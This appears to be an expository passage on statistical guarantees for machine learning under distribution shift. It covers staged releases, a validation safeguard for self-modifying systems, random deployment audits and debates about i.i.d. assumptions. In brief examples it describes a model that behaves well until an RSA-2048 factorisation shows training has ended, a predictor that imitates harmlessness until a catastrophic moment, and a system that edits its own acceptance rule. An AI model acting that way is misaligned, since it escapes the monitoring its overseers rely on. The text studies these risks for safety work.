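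In a *staged release*, a company gives a new version to 1% of its users, then to 10%, and then to everyone. If it picks the users at random, the first stage tests the version on the same mix of people who will use it later, and a bad version harms few of them. But people's reactions can depend on how many others have the new version. Suppose a navigation app has 10,000 drivers, and its new version sends them down a side street with room for 300 more cars. At the first stage, 100 drivers get through easily. At the second, 1,000 drivers block the street. A guarantee for the next stage therefore requires a limit on how far the expansion can move the distribution, and results from earlier stages cannot establish that limit. Each stage also has to last long enough for people to react, which delays the release. If the company uses a stage's data to revise the version, it needs new data to test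 the revision.

### Systems that modify themselves

A system might also change its own learning process, for instance by adding features, tools or a larger network. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study when a PAC guarantee survives such changes. Their *reachable family* is the union of all the classes of rules the system could adopt under its own criteria for accepting changes. They prove that a guarantee for every possible distribution survives if and only if this union has finite VC dimension.

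If the reachable family has finite VC dimension, uniform convergence holds for all of it at once, and therefore for whichever rule the system ends up with. If the dimension is infinite, then by a classical lower bound, no sample size is enough for every distribution. For example, suppose a system classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial. With polynomials of degree up to d, the VC dimension is d + 1. If the system may raise the degree without limit whenever this improves the fit, the reachable family has infinite dimension, even though the class in use at any time has a finite one.

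Limiting the VC dimension of each class separately is not enough either. A class that contains a single rule has VC dimension 0, but the union of enough such classes can contain every possible rule.

Wang and colleagues propose a safeguard, *Two-Gate*, with two conditions. First, the new class must lie within a family of limited capacity that the developers fixed before anyone used the validation data. Second, the error on the validation data must fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the accuracy of the validation estimates across the whole family. The estimates for the old and new rules may each be wrong by as much as ε, so the true error falls by at least τ. The same validation data can be used to test every proposed change because the estimates are accurate to within ε for all rules in the family at once.

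This safeguard can be very strict. With 1,000 rules and 2,120 validation examples, ε is 0.05, so with a margin τ of 0.01, each accepted change must lower the measured error by at least 11 points. Suppose the true error starts at 30% and the best rule in the family has an error of 10%. The measured error can then start no higher than 35% and end no lower than 5%, so the system can accept at most two changes. The safeguard works only if the system cannot weaken it. A system that may edit its own acceptance rule needs another safeguard for those edits, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this regress.

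The analysis assumes that the data remain i.i.d. draws from a fixed distribution, so the theorem covers a system that rewrites its model but not one whose changes also affect its data. Bounded capacity would not have protected the delivery robot, whose error rate rose because its planner chose new routes, not because its labelling rule changed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that interactive data would require other tools, such as martingale bounds or importance weighting. Their impossibility result concerns guarantees that hold for every distribution, so a system with unlimited capacity may still do well on the data it encounters, as large neural networks often do.

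### Matching validation to deployment

AI safety researchers have debated which data need to match. On one view, people can use testing to bound a system's failure rate only if the validation cases come from the same distribution as the deployment cases. The training cases can come from a different distribution. If they are unsuitable, the model will perform badly, but people will see this in validation. Matching training to validation makes the system capable, but the bound doesn't depend on it.

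Random checks during deployment can create the second match. Suppose that after each decision, a random number generator selects it for a full check with probability 1%. The chance that 299 failures all escape the checks is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. If the checks find no failures among 100,000 decisions, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that there were fewer than 299, a rate below 0.3%. This holds even if the system learns, its users react and the distribution changes every day, because the calculation relies only on the independence of the random selections. The system must be unable to predict which decisions people will check, and the checks must detect every failure among the decisions selected. The result applies only to the 100,000 decisions already made.

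Some researchers think such checks do more than ordinary i.i.d. sampling, because people could check the system's justification instead of working out the right answer themselves. Critics reply that random selection produces i.i.d. samples, to which the usual theorem applies. They also point out that accepting a justification adds the assumption that people find only correct answers convincing.

Even with a random split of the data, testing can differ from use. A common example involves RSA-2048, a very large number published as a factoring challenge. A model could behave well until its input contained the factors, which would show that training was over. No test run before the number was factored would reveal the change in behaviour.

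*False assumptions and leaky abstractions in machine learning and AI safety*, a post by Krueger, treats enforcing such assumptions as a research topic. Machine learning often assumes i.i.d. data even when researchers know the assumption is false, and nobody fully understands the failures that can result. Most experiments avoid the issue by splitting a fixed dataset at random. Krueger recommends building settings in which the assumptions can fail, then testing ways to enforce them. The unit tests for hidden incentives are such a setting, and context swapping is the method of enforcement.

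LessWrong's entry on *distributional shifts* questions whether better guarantees for non-i.i.d. data would remove the main danger. Its example is *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised prediction method that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. It does not assume i.i.d. data, and its error bounds hold after finitely many observations. But one of its programs could imitate a harmless predictor until a wrong answer would be catastrophic, and then give that answer. The bounds allow this because, like regret bounds, they limit total error but not when errors occur. A random check of 1% of decisions would have only a 1% chance of selecting that answer, and it might come too late to prevent the harm.
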